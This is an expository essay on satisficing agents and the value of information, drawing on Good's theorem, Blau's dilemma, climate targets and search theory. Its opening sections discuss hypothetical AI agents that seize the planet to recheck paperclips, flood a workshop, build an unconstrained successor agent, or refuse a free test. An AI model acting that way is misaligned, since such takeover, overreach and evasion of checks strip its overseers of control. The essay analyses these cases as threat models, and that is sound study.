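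A participant in *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. Another pointed out that making paperclips disturbs the world a little, so the ban on disturbance would presumably begin only once they were made. The agent could do all its checking before then. With no penalty for delay, it might take over the planet, build a heavily defended factory and recheck the design for ages before making exactly ten paperclips and shutting down.

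The participant who told this story admitted that the probabilities might not work out that way. For the story to work, the agent would have to think that people were more likely to stop it from making paperclips straight away than to defeat its takeover. A deadline would help by limiting the time for preparation. The story also fits Good's theorem better than endless recounting does, because the theorem is about gathering information before acting.

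### The 95 percent rule

In all these replies, the agent still maximizes its probability of success. If it instead accepts any policy whose probability of success reaches a threshold, it is an expected-utility satisficer. In the example with the 1 percent risk, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 doesn't need to check, since its first plan has a 0.99 chance of success. With a threshold of 0.9995, it needs two checks, because one check raises the chance of success only to 0.999. The number of checks it needs is the same even when checking takes no time or resources.

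The agent must be able to reach the threshold. At a threshold of 1, no number of checks is enough. If the agent may have the memory fault that no recount can reveal, recounting cannot reach even 0.9995, and the agent must find another kind of check or it has no acceptable policy. A threshold that is too strict can therefore cause the endless checking it was meant to prevent.

Arbital considers a broom that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This broom can find a policy that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and stop, so it no longer faces an endless series of policies that it rates as better and better. Arbital says the rule appears to make the job a limited one "so far as we know". But the rule also allows the broom to flood the workshop, since a flood would fill the cauldron too. *Superintelligence* raises the same worry about an agent that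 takes the first plan with a 95 percent chance of success, because the first plan it thinks of may be the one that maximizes the probability of success. The threshold therefore removes the need to keep checking, but doesn't determine which of the passing plans the agent will choose.

The journalist Tom Chivers asked Yudkowsky about a 95 percent rule for the broom, and Yudkowsky answered that he knew of no failure it would predictably cause. Readers later disagreed about how much he had conceded. One took him to mean only that no flaw was obvious, and that he would expect to find one after a few minutes or hours of thought, as a cryptographer would with an amateur's system.

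Yudkowsky warned Chivers that whether a job is limited depends on the whole machine, not just its stated goal. His example was a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks compete, one producing something such as an image and the other looking for flaws in it. A machine might need to be only 95 percent sure about the cauldron and still contain two networks that put unlimited effort into beating each other. Arbital gives a simpler example of a part of the machine that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible.

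Some readers described more specific failures. In one story, the broom fills the cauldron, destroys everything around it, and installs a random device with a slightly less than 5 percent chance of destroying the cauldron, to keep the probability of success as close as possible to 95 percent. In another, the broom has to maximize its chance of success without going above 97 percent. It takes over the world with a plan that has a 2 percent chance of failing, then builds a randomized bucket filler to bring its overall chance of success to exactly 97 percent. Both stories change the original rule, under which the agent accepts any probability of at least 95 percent. That agent has no reason to lower its probability to 95 percent, and it isn't maximizing up to a limit.

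Two other objections are stronger. The broom could satisfy the rule by building a second agent without the rule, if that were an easy way to get the cauldron filled. And designers may be unable to apply the rule to a neural network that plans internally, where they can't reach the planning.

A 95 percent rule can also go wrong if the designers put it in the goal instead of in the test for acceptable policies. Suppose the broom gets utility 1 if it is at least 95 percent sure at 1 p.m. that the cauldron is full, and 0 otherwise. At 12:59, when it's too late to add water, the broom is 99 percent sure. A free and perfect test would have a 1 percent chance of showing that the cauldron isn't full, and the broom would then get 0. Without the test it is sure to get 1, so it refuses to look. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the broom's beliefs are now part of the outcome and the observation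 changes them. A broom that accepts any policy with a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron doesn't have this reason to avoid the test.

### What the agent is unsure about

So far the agent has mostly doubted the outcome, such as whether there are really 32 good paperclips, but it might also doubt its own calculations. Bostrom's agent builds computers partly to clarify its thinking. Good's theorem doesn't cover that kind of work because the proof assumes the agent already knows what its evidence implies.

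Suppose an agent calculates that its plan has a 0.99 chance of success, but thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the calculation is worthless, in which case the chance of success would be 0.5. Its overall probability of success is then 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.98, which passes a threshold of 0.95. If checking the paperclips does not reduce the risk that the calculation is worthless, no number of checks can raise this probability above 0.99, so checking cannot get the agent to a threshold of 0.9995. An agent with a modest threshold can therefore meet it despite a fair amount of self-doubt, provided that it can estimate that doubt sensibly.

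Doubt about where the threshold lies is a different case. An agent with its own built-in threshold has no such doubt, but an agent whose threshold stands for what somebody else wants may be unsure of it. When Mickey says "full", the broom might think there is a 95 percent chance that 90 percent full will do and a 5 percent chance that he wants the cauldron full to the brim. If the broom can fill it to the brim, it succeeds either way and has nothing to gain by asking him. Asking might seem to be worth up to 0.05, because filling the cauldron to 90 percent has at most a 0.95 chance of success, but that comparison leaves out the option of filling it to the brim.

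Doubt about the threshold can therefore lead the broom to do more work without looking at anything or asking anyone. This doesn't happen when overshooting is also a failure, as it is for the agent that must make exactly a million paperclips. If that agent isn't sure whether slightly bent paperclips count, making a few spares won't solve the problem, so it has a reason to ask. Some critics of the paperclip argument think questions like this weaken it, because an agent that wants paperclips would be much less of a threat if something had to have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip.

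## The view that a satisficer may be better off not knowing

Bostrom's paperclip agent never expects to lose by checking, because it maximizes the probability of success. Other agents that want only a good-enough plan can expect to lose from free information, and some of them should refuse it. The best-known case is the planner under a chance constraint, which picks the plan that uses the fewest resources among those likely enough to succeed. An expected-utility satisficer can also expect to lose from free information if it makes its choice again each time it learns something.

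### Blau's dilemma

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced this kind of planning as a way to find good rules for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which such a planner puts a negative value on free information. In that example, perfect information has an even lower value than the partial information in a sample.

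This invented example is simpler than Blau's. A town needs a power station. Demand will be 100 units with probability 0.96 and 200 units with probability 0.04. Each unit of capacity costs 1. The planner wants to spend as little as possible, but the station must meet demand with probability at least 0.95.

Without any information, the planner builds 100 units at a cost of 100. These suffice with probability 0.96, which meets the planner's threshold. With a free and perfect forecast, the planner still builds 100 if the forecast is for low demand, but has to build 200 if it is for high demand, because anything less would be certain to fall short. The expected cost is then 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 200 = 104, so the forecast has a value of −4.

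Suppose the planner instead gets a warning that comes in half of the high-demand cases and never otherwise. The warning comes with probability 0.02, and the planner then builds 200 units. If no warning comes, the probability of high demand is only about 0.02, so 100 units are enough. The expected cost is 0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 100 = 102, and the warning has a value of −2. As in Blau's example, the warning and the perfect forecast both have negative value, and the perfect forecast is worse.

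With the forecast, the town spends 4 units more but never runs short, whereas without it the town runs short 4 percent of the time. The townspeople might think that well worth the money, but the planner gives no credit for reliability beyond 95 percent, so for the planner the forecast only adds expense. Lorenz (2011), in *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, a thesis that includes an article written with Matthias Schmidt and two other colleagues, traces the problem to two features of such planning. What the planner learns changes which plans it may choose, and its objective doesn't count the benefit of meeting the condition.

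Ramsey's diagram also shows this. For a maximizer, the line showing the expected utility of the best plan never bends downwards. If we count cost as negative utility, this planner's line is flat at −100 until the probability of high demand reaches 0.05, then drops to −200. Because of the drop, the line's average height at the planner's possible new probabilities can be lower than its height at the old probability.

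Some partial information is far worse than the perfect forecast. Suppose a rumour will move the probability of high demand from 0.04 to either 0.06 or 0.02, with equal chance. At 0.06, 100 units suffice with a probability of only 0.94, so the planner must build 200. The expected cost rises to 150, and the rumour has a value of −50. The rumour carries very little information, but half the time it is enough to force the larger build. Blau's ordering, which ranks perfect information lowest, therefore does not hold in general.

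Information can also help this planner. If the probability of high demand had been 0.06 from the start, then without a forecast the planner would have had to build 200 units. A perfect forecast would have reduced its expected cost to 106, so the forecast would have been worth 94. The planner loses from information when a cheap plan is already acceptable and the information might make it unacceptable.

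### The dispute over Blau's example

Charnes and Cooper did not accept that their method had this flaw. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they disputed Blau's reading of his results and complained that he had only sketched the wider objections he drew from them.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) took Blau's side in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared chance-constrained programming with a method in which the planner can correct its first decision later, at a cost. They judged chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little sign that people used them with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper (1983) answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that their critics had made up a very simple example to indict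 the whole method and analysed it wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) called this tangential in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* and stood by their conclusions.

In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), Jagannathan calculated the value of a sample to a planner that updates by conditionalization. To avoid negative values, he let the planner trade cost against the probability of breaking the constraint. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that this changed the problem. Information doesn't have negative value for a planner that maximizes a utility function, but Blau's planner doesn't have one, so Jagannathan's result could not refute Blau's example.

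LaValle also claimed that Jagannathan's utility function had to be linear in one of its terms, and Jagannathan offered a counterexample in *Response* (1987). Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information while keeping to chance constraints.

LaValle's main objection doesn't depend on who was right about linearity. In the power station example, the informed planner spends 104 and the uninformed one spends 100, whatever some other planner's utility function may be. Lorenz and his co-authors take a similar view. They acknowledge that Charnes and Cooper criticized details of their opponents' papers, but they say LaValle's earlier *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) rigorously confirmed the problem. That paper compared the best achievable results under different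 assumptions about what the planner will learn.

### Why a chance constraint makes knowledge harmful

Expected-utility maximizers obey a condition called independence. If an agent prefers one gamble to another, it should keep that preference after we mix the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into both. Planners under a chance constraint can violate this condition.

Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that a fire will destroy the power station, whatever its size. The small station now meets demand with probability 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.93, which fails the test. The large station meets demand with probability 0.97 and passes. A planner that preferred 100 units before considering the fire must now build 200, even though the fire is equally likely and equally bad for both stations.

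Lorenz and his co-authors connect this with Peter Wakker's 1988 proof that information can make an agent worse off if the agent violates independence, correctly foresees its own later choices, and is a consequentialist. A consequentialist here chooses only by what can still happen and ignores risks it ran earlier or would have run if things had gone differently. The planner in the example is a consequentialist because it applies the 95 percent rule to each forecast separately.

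Giving up foresight would not help the planner, because it would then accept the forecast and spend more than it had expected to. The planner could instead stop being a consequentialist, by judging whole policies, or stop violating independence, by replacing the constraint.

### Climate targets

Many real targets are chance constraints. A bank that limits its value at risk, for example, requires its losses to stay below some amount with at least a stated probability. Lorenz and his co-authors focus mainly on the target of keeping global warming below 2°C. Nobody can guarantee that outcome at a tolerable cost, if at all, so they read the target as a limit on the probability of going above 2°C.

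Their own example concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4°C. A lenient policy keeps the world below the limit only if the sensitivity is 2, a middling policy works if it is 2 or 3, and a strict policy works in all three cases. The planner tolerates a 50 percent risk of failure, so without learning the sensitivity it chooses the middling policy, which has a risk of one third. If it learns the sensitivity first, it chooses the least strict policy that works for that value, so it ends up with each policy a third of the time. If the policies cost 1, 2 and 6, for example, learning raises the expected cost from 2 to 3. Learning does harm whenever the average cost of the lenient and strict policies is greater than the cost of the middling one.

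Lorenz and his co-authors get the same losses when learning only narrows the range of likely sensitivities. The rumour about electricity demand, which also left plenty of uncertainty, did more harm than the perfect forecast. Both results count against the possible objection that perfect knowledge makes the target unfairly strict, since a planner that knows the truth has to remove the risk altogether instead of halving it.

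Learning can also make a target impossible. Suppose no policy keeps the world below the limit if the sensitivity is 4. Without learning, the middling policy still meets the target. Once the planner learns that the sensitivity is 4, no policy does, and the rule no longer offers any guidance. Falling back on the cheapest policy would mean not cutting emissions at all, which Lorenz and his co-authors call clearly unsatisfactory. A laxer limit of 3 or 4°C might make the target achievable again, but learning could still leave the planner worse off. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (2023) still treats both impossible targets and negative values of information as problems for climate policies based on uncertain temperature targets.

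Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving learning out. Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, look for the cheapest way to stay below a temperature limit with a chosen level of confidence, and assume that scientific uncertainty stays the same throughout the modelled period. They argue that nobody knows what scientists will learn or when, and that estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed very little over several decades. They add that learning would have to be very fast to affect near-term choices such as the 2030 carbon price, though they accept that it would affect later ones. This is a reasonable defence for a planner that has to act now, but such a model can't be used to judge whether better climate measurements would be worth paying for.

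### One constraint for the whole policy

The planner can instead apply its 95 percent rule once, to its whole policy, before it learns anything. Its uninformed plan, to build 100 units regardless of the forecast, is then still acceptable. By Good's argument, the best policy with the forecast therefore can't cost more than the best plan without it.

In fact it costs less, because the planner can build 100 units if the forecast is for low demand and nothing if it is for high demand. This policy passes because it meets demand with probability 0.96, and its expected cost is 96. With the warning instead of the forecast, the planner builds nothing after a warning and 100 units otherwise, at an expected cost of 98. The perfect forecast is now worth 4 and the warning is worth 2.

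But the planner now builds no power station when it knows that the town will need a big one. The rule lets it fail 5 percent of the time, and it saves the most money by failing when success would be expensive. Similarly, if the climate planner is allowed a 50 percent risk, it can hold warming below the limit when the climate sensitivity is 2 or 3 and do nothing when it is 4. Lorenz and his co-authors consider it questionable to recommend giving up on the worst case merely because things would have gone well in the others.

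The informed planner's shortages are worse than the uninformed planner's, although a defender could point out that they are equally likely, since both plans leave the town short in exactly the high-demand cases. In those cases the town needs 200 units. It gets 100 from the uninformed planner and none from the informed one. The rule counts only whether capacity is sufficient, so it gives the planner no credit for the first 100 units. The saving of 4 comes from not building them.

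The planner must also stick to its policy. Once it knows that demand will be high, the policy of building nothing has no chance of success. A planner that then reapplied the 95 percent rule would build 200 units, and its expected cost would return to 104. If it foresees this, it has the same reason as before to refuse the forecast.

### Putting a price on failure

Lorenz and his co-authors recommend replacing the constraint with a penalty, an approach they call cost-risk analysis. The planner minimizes the cost of its plan plus the probability of failure times a penalty for failure. Because the penalty is multiplied by a probability, the planner is in effect maximizing expected utility, so Good's theorem applies.

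With a penalty of 500 for a shortage, the uninformed planner still builds 100 units, and its total is 100 + 0.04 × 500 = 120. With a perfect forecast, it always meets demand, and its total is 104. The table compares this planner with the others and with one that must be certain of meeting demand.

| Planner's rule | No information | Warning | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95 percent after every message | 100 | 102 | 104 |
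| At least 95 percent for the whole policy | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Certain to meet demand | 200 | 200 | 104 |
| Penalty of 500 for a shortage (total includes the expected penalty) | 120 | 112 | 104 |

Only the planner in the first row loses from information, because it tolerates some failure and then applies the same tolerance again to every message. The planner that demands certainty doesn't lose, because a plan that works in every possible case still works after any news. But demanding certainty is expensive, and for the climate it may be impossible.

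Someone also has to set the penalty, and Lorenz and his co-authors admit that people find it hard to say how much cost they would accept to avoid a given risk. One could instead choose a penalty that leads an uninformed planner to the plan it would have picked under the original target. In the power station example, though, any penalty between about 104 and 2,500 leads the uninformed planner to build 100 units, and over that range the value of a perfect forecast runs from 4 to 96. We may therefore learn very little about what information is worth from what the planner would do without it.

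A fixed penalty doesn't always stop the planner from giving up. If a shortage of any size costs 150, a planner that knows demand will be high builds nothing, because a big station would cost 200. A penalty of 1.5 for each missing unit prevents this. Each unit of capacity costs 1 and saves 1.5, so the planner builds all 200. A climate planner can similarly penalize every degree above the limit in every year.

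The penalty needn't change the planner's policy much. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes how Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz compared the penalty with a fixed target in a model of the economy and the climate. After they updated the climate part of the model, the two approaches gave nearly equivalent results. They then combined the penalty with an explicit estimate of warming's damage to farming, health and worker productivity. These known kinds of damage accounted for 58 percent of the risk captured by a 2°C target that the planner must meet with 65 percent probability.

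A planner with a penalty no longer satisfices, however, because it regards no level of risk as good enough and will always pay for a little more safety if the price is low enough. The planner can keep a threshold and still avoid Blau's problem by putting the threshold on cost instead and maximizing its chance of success. *Satisficing Models Under Uncertainty* (Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, 2022) credits Charnes and Cooper themselves (1963) with first putting satisficing into a mathematical model that maximizes the probability of success. If the power station may never cost more than 100, the planner builds 100 units and meets demand with probability 0.96, with or without the forecast. The forecast is worth nothing, but it does no harm, because the planner can afford the same plans whatever it learns.

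### A satisficer that chooses afresh

An expected-utility satisficer has no chance constraint, but gathering information can also leave it worse off. Suppose that after each observation it drops its earlier plan and picks at random among the plans that now meet its threshold, an expected utility of 6. Plan D yields a utility of 12 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and plan E yields 6 or 0. Both succeed in the same state of the world, which has a probability of one half.

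| What the agent knows | Plan D | Plan E | Acceptable plans | The agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 3 | D | 6 |
| Both plans will succeed | 12 | 6 | D and E | 9 |
| Both plans will fail | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

If the agent doesn't look, it takes D and expects 6. If it looks first, it has an even chance of expecting 9 or 0, for an average of 4.5. A free and perfect test therefore has a value of −1.5.

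The test can leave the satisficer worse off only if the news is good. Before the test, E's expected utility is too low for the agent to accept it. Once the agent knows that both plans will succeed, E just reaches the threshold, and the agent is as likely to take it as to take D. After bad news both plans yield nothing, so there is no gain to offset this loss. D is never worse than E and sometimes better, so a maximizer would take D either way, and the test would have no value to it. Good's theorem doesn't cover the satisficer because, like Skyrms's compulsive loser, the satisficer may not pick the best act after looking.

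An agent of this kind must not look if its threshold is above 4.5 but no higher than 6, because taking D without looking is acceptable and looking, which is worth only 4.5, is not. An agent with a threshold of 4 may look, even though it expects to do worse by looking. An agent with a threshold of 3 loses nothing by looking, because it would otherwise have chosen at random between D and E.

An agent that chooses afresh can also gain from looking. In the earlier example, plan A yields 6 for sure and plan B yields 10 or 0. With a threshold of 5.5, the agent takes A if it doesn't look. If it looks and the result is good, both plans are acceptable and it expects 8. If the result is bad, it takes A and gets 6. Looking therefore yields 7 on average, a gain of 1, compared with a gain of 2 for a maximizer. The agent gains because a good result makes a better plan acceptable, whereas in the example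 with D and E it makes a worse one acceptable.

The loss with D and E would also disappear if good news raised the agent's threshold, as Simon's account of changing thresholds suggests it might. Any threshold above 6 and up to 12 would rule out E again once the agent knew that both plans would succeed. The agent loses because it keeps the threshold it set when it was uncertain.

### An agent that wants neither too little nor too much

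The doubly bounded satisficer is a proposed agent that aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Its inventor was looking for an agent that wouldn't turn itself into a maximizer. An ordinary satisficer might do so, since maximizing is one way to reach a threshold, but maximizing could take a doubly bounded satisficer above its upper limit.

Such an agent can behave oddly. Suppose it will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its utility will be whichever number it picks. Picking at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always picking the higher number gives 2/3. If the band is narrow and lies somewhere between these, the agent needs a policy in between. It could pick the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. Both numbers are above 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the higher one then averages 5/6. Half the time only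 one of them is above 1/2, and a random pick averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter of cases a random pick averages 1/4. The policy is therefore worth

¼ × 5/6 + ½ × 1/2 + ¼ × 1/4 = 25/48,

or about 0.52. An agent with a narrow band around 25/48 would be content with this policy, although it is hard to think of a natural goal that would lead a maximizer to adopt it.

Information can leave this agent without an acceptable plan, no matter what it learns. Suppose it wants an expected utility between 5 and 7, and its only plan, D, yields a utility of 12 or 0 with equal probability. D's expected utility is 6, so D is acceptable. After a test that reveals the outcome with certainty, D's expected utility is either 12 or 0, both of which are outside the range.

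The inventor's remedy is for the agent to change itself before it learns anything. If it can turn itself into an agent that ignores the coming information, it can carry out the plan it would have chosen without that information, so free information can't harm it. This is Good's argument, except that it relies on the agent's ability to bind itself instead of assuming that the agent will choose well later. An agent that can't bind itself may prefer not to know, depending partly on how it breaks ties.

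The inventor also considers agents whose acceptable range has a gap in it. Suppose an agent accepts only expected utilities between 0 and 2 or between 8 and 10. A test has two equally likely results, and the agent might have a plan worth 2 after one and a plan worth 8 after the other. Each plan is acceptable after its result, but the policy as a whole is worth 5, which is not acceptable. An ordinary threshold can't cause this conflict, because the average of several numbers that all reach a threshold must reach it too. An ordinary satisficer that chooses afresh after each result can fall short of its threshold on average only if some result leaves it without an acceptable plan, as the bad result does in the example with D and E.

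### Judging policies or judging steps

An agent that applies its threshold to whole policies never loses an acceptable policy by receiving free information. This is not guaranteed if the agent reapplies its threshold after each observation, because the plan it would have carried out without the information may no longer meet the threshold.

The protection works only if the agent keeps to its policy after learning the information. With D and E, an agent that judges whole policies accepts only those that take D if both plans will succeed, and each of these policies is worth 6. If the agent learns that both will succeed, it must turn down E, even though E then also offers 6. Its reason is that E belongs to a policy that looked inadequate beforehand, which a consequentialist would not count as a reason. Some agents may therefore find it easier to refuse to look than to look and keep to the policy.

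Even an agent that does follow through is protected only against missing the threshold. Suppose one plan pays 10 for sure, another pays nothing, and the threshold is 5. Without information, the agent takes the first plan and gets 10. If it can first watch a coin toss that has no bearing on either plan, it gains two new policies, each of which takes the 10 on one result and nothing on the other. Both have an expected utility of 5, so both are acceptable. An agent that picks at random among the three acceptable policies then expects only about 6.7, whereas one that chose afresh after the toss would get 10. A whole-policy satisficer can avoid the loss if its tie-breaking rule keeps the original plan unless another policy has a higher expected utility.

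## The view that satisficing is the best way to search when information costs something

Economists who study search derive a satisficer's threshold from the cost of searching. On their view, an agent that takes the first good-enough offer may be maximizing expected utility, because it accounts for the cost of each search as well as the quality of what it finds.

### How many sellers to visit

In *The Economics of Information* (1961), Stigler asked how long a buyer should keep comparing prices. Sellers often charge different prices for the same product. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets, even after some haggling.

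In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. The lowest price found averages $2.25 after two visits, $2.125 after three and about $2.06 after four, so each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. The buyer should keep visiting sellers until the next visit would save less than it costs, mostly in time. People should therefore search longer when they are spending more, and less when their time is worth more.

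Stigler's buyer chooses in advance how many sellers to visit. But a buyer who planned on three visits and finds a price of $2 at the first shop has no reason to make the other two. It is better to decide after each price whether to continue, and an agent that does this needs a threshold.

### The stopping rule

Suppose an agent looks at offers one at a time, at a cost of c each. The offers are independent draws from a distribution that the agent knows, and it can go back to any offer it has already seen. Call the best offer so far y. The next offer, x, helps only if it is higher than y, and the agent then gains x − y. Before its cost, one more look is therefore worth

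E[max(x − y, 0)],

where E stands for the average over everything the next offer might be. If the agent can't accept an offer unseen, this is the value of the information in the next look. As Good's theorem requires, it is never negative.

The value of another look shrinks as y rises. At some level z it exactly equals the cost:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The agent should keep looking while its best offer is below z, and accept the first offer of at least z. It doesn't have to think more than one look ahead, because its best offer so far can only go up. If one more look isn't worth its cost now, no later look will be either.

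If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next one beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. So c = (1 − z)²/2, which gives

z = 1 − √(2c)

for any cost up to 0.5. Each offer passes with probability 1 − z, so the agent needs 1/(1 − z) looks on average.

At a cost of 0.02 per look, the threshold z is 0.8 and the agent looks five times on average. The offer it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, and it spends an average of 0.1 on looking, leaving 0.8. This equals the threshold because an agent holding an offer of exactly z is indifferent between stopping and searching on, so searching on must be worth z. If the agent had to fix the number of looks in advance, as Stigler's buyer does, its best choice would be six, which would leave it with about 0.74 on average.

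At a cost of 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the agent looks ten times on average. Cutting the cost to a quarter doubles the average number of looks and halves the distance between the threshold and the best possible offer.

### When the options differ

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended the rule to options that differ. His searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of prizes, and she can keep only the best prize she finds. Weitzman proved that she should give each box its own threshold, using the same formula as before. She should open the box with the highest threshold first, and stop once her best prize is above the threshold of every box still closed.

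This can lead to a surprising order. In Weitzman's example, simplified here by leaving out delays and interest, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Researching alpha costs 15 and will save the firm either 100 or 55, with equal chance. Researching omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone only 28, but the firm should start with omega because its threshold is 140 and alpha's is 70.

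Starting with omega is worth 78, and starting with alpha is worth 75. A firm that starts with alpha will go on to omega whatever it finds, because both possible results, 55 and 100, are below 140. A firm that starts with omega can skip alpha if omega succeeds, which happens a fifth of the time and saves 15, or 3 on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, makes the same point about a similar example, where opening the risky box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

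Omega will probably fail, but that is only a weak reason not to research it early, because the firm can ignore a bad result. Good's proof relies on the same freedom. Weitzman shows that spreading out the prizes above a box's threshold raises the threshold, and that changing the prizes below it has no effect on the threshold.

Pandora tries the best prospects first, so her threshold for stopping falls as the search goes on. Simon's agent also lowers its threshold after failures, but Pandora lowers hers because she is maximizing. If all the boxes were alike, her threshold would stay the same until she ran out of them.

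Weitzman also considers boxes that either hold a prize or are empty. If all the prizes are equal, Pandora should first open the box with the highest probability of success per dollar. Simon worked on this kind of problem with the statistician Joseph Kadane in 1975. *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (Geiger and Barnett, 1991) describes Simon and Kadane's example, in which treasure may lie at various depths at several sites. Any treasure will do, and the digger wants to find one at the lowest expected cost.

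Suppose one spot costs 1 to dig and has a 20 percent chance of holding treasure, and another costs 6 and has a 60 percent chance. The first has the better ratio of chance to cost, 0.2 against 0.1. Starting there costs 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8 on average, and starting at the other spot costs 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. Depth complicates this, because the digger has to remove the upper layers first. A top layer that costs 10 and has a 10 percent chance has a ratio of only 0.01 by itself, but if the layer beneath it costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance, the two together have a ratio of about 0.075.

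Simon and Kadane did not derive a threshold from costs, because they assumed that any treasure was good enough. Their digger satisfices by accepting whatever treasure it finds, and maximizes only when choosing how to search.

Weitzman admits that many of his assumptions are unrealistic. Pandora never loses a prize she has found, never opens two boxes at once, has no deadline, and learns nothing from one box about the others. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam 1999) relaxes the last assumption and shows that threshold rules remain best for a large class of ways of learning about the options during the search.

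Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher take a box without opening it, and found that this option can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best point to stop. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an unseen offer is worth 0.5 on average, and the agent does best to take one without looking when a look costs more than 0.125.

### Simon's reply

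In his Nobel lecture, Simon said he had shown in 1956, for a man selling a house, that a threshold could be derived from maximization. He also complained that Stigler had poured search theory back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

Simon objected that Stigler's approach requires too much of the agent. To derive its threshold, an agent must estimate the costs and benefits of further search, and making these estimates itself takes effort. Simon's agent has a threshold because its situation is too complex for such calculations. Simon allowed that thresholds that adapt to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as maximizing with search costs included.

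Simon accepted exact solutions to simplified problems. He and three colleagues had once worked out how a factory should smooth its production by assuming that all its costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute. But he thought that the best rule for a simplified problem is at most satisfactory in the real world. The same is true of the economists' stopping rule if the searcher doesn't know the distribution of offers. Stigler noted that a buyer entering a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so doesn't know how long to search.

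The next table compares the best threshold at each cost with a fixed threshold of 0.8, for offers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each threshold's worth is the average accepted offer minus the average cost of the search.

| Cost of a look | Best threshold | Average looks | Worth of the best threshold | Worth of a fixed threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
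| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | about 0.9 |
| 0 | None | The search never ends | None | 0.9 |

The fixed threshold is optimal when a look costs 0.02. If the cost is four times as high, the agent loses a sixth of what it could have had, and if it is a quarter as high, the agent loses less than 3 percent. The threshold is therefore a fairly good choice for an agent that can't estimate the cost.

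A fixed threshold can do much worse if the agent is wrong about the offers. If they run only from 0 to 0.7, an agent that insists on 0.8 will search forever and pay for every look, unless it lowers its threshold, as Simon's agent does after repeated failure. An agent that knew the true range would accept any offer of at least about 0.53 if each look cost 0.02.

### When looking is free

As the cost of a look falls, the best threshold rises towards 1 and the average number of looks grows without limit. The average total spent on looking still falls, from 0.1 when a look costs 0.02 to 0.05 when it costs 0.005. When looking costs nothing, only an offer of exactly 1 would end the search, and the agent has no chance of seeing one. If looking costs nothing and there are finitely many offers, the agent looks at all of them and takes the best.

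So a threshold derived from costs disappears when information is free, which is the case Good's theorem covers. A fixed threshold stays the same, so an agent that accepts anything from 0.8 up still looks five times on average and then stops. This agent and the economists' agent behave identically when a look costs 0.02, and we can tell them apart only by changing that cost. The economists' agent would be making a mistake by its own standards if it turned down a free look that might improve its choice.

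An endless supply of free looks is a problem for a maximizer too. If it never stops looking, it gets nothing. Any threshold below 1 is better than that, but there is always a higher one below 1 that would do better still. Tucker calls cases like this "Ever Better Situations". His example is a genie who will give you any amount of well-being you ask for, however large. According to Tucker, the philosopher Roy Sorensen holds that any request would be irrational, while many others think you may reasonably ask for some very large amount. If those others are right, even a committed maximizer sometimes has to settle for good enough, without a search cost to help it work out what that is.

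### Satisficing that isn't about costs

Some philosophers have defended settling for less even when searching costs nothing and the better option is in plain view. The best-known defence is Michael Slote's 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*. Tucker reports two of Slote's cases, in which one person turns down a snack that would do them some good and another sells a house for less than the highest offer. Slote thinks such people always have some reason to choose the better option, but that not needing it can be a reason to decline it.

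Tucker argues that this isn't quite satisficing. He calls it motivated submaximization, which means aiming at the best but accepting less because of a competing consideration, such as a duty to one's family or somebody's rights. A satisficer in Tucker's sense aims only at the good enough, and does so for its own sake. Tucker thinks that most supposed defences of satisficing, including Slote's, defend motivated submaximization instead.

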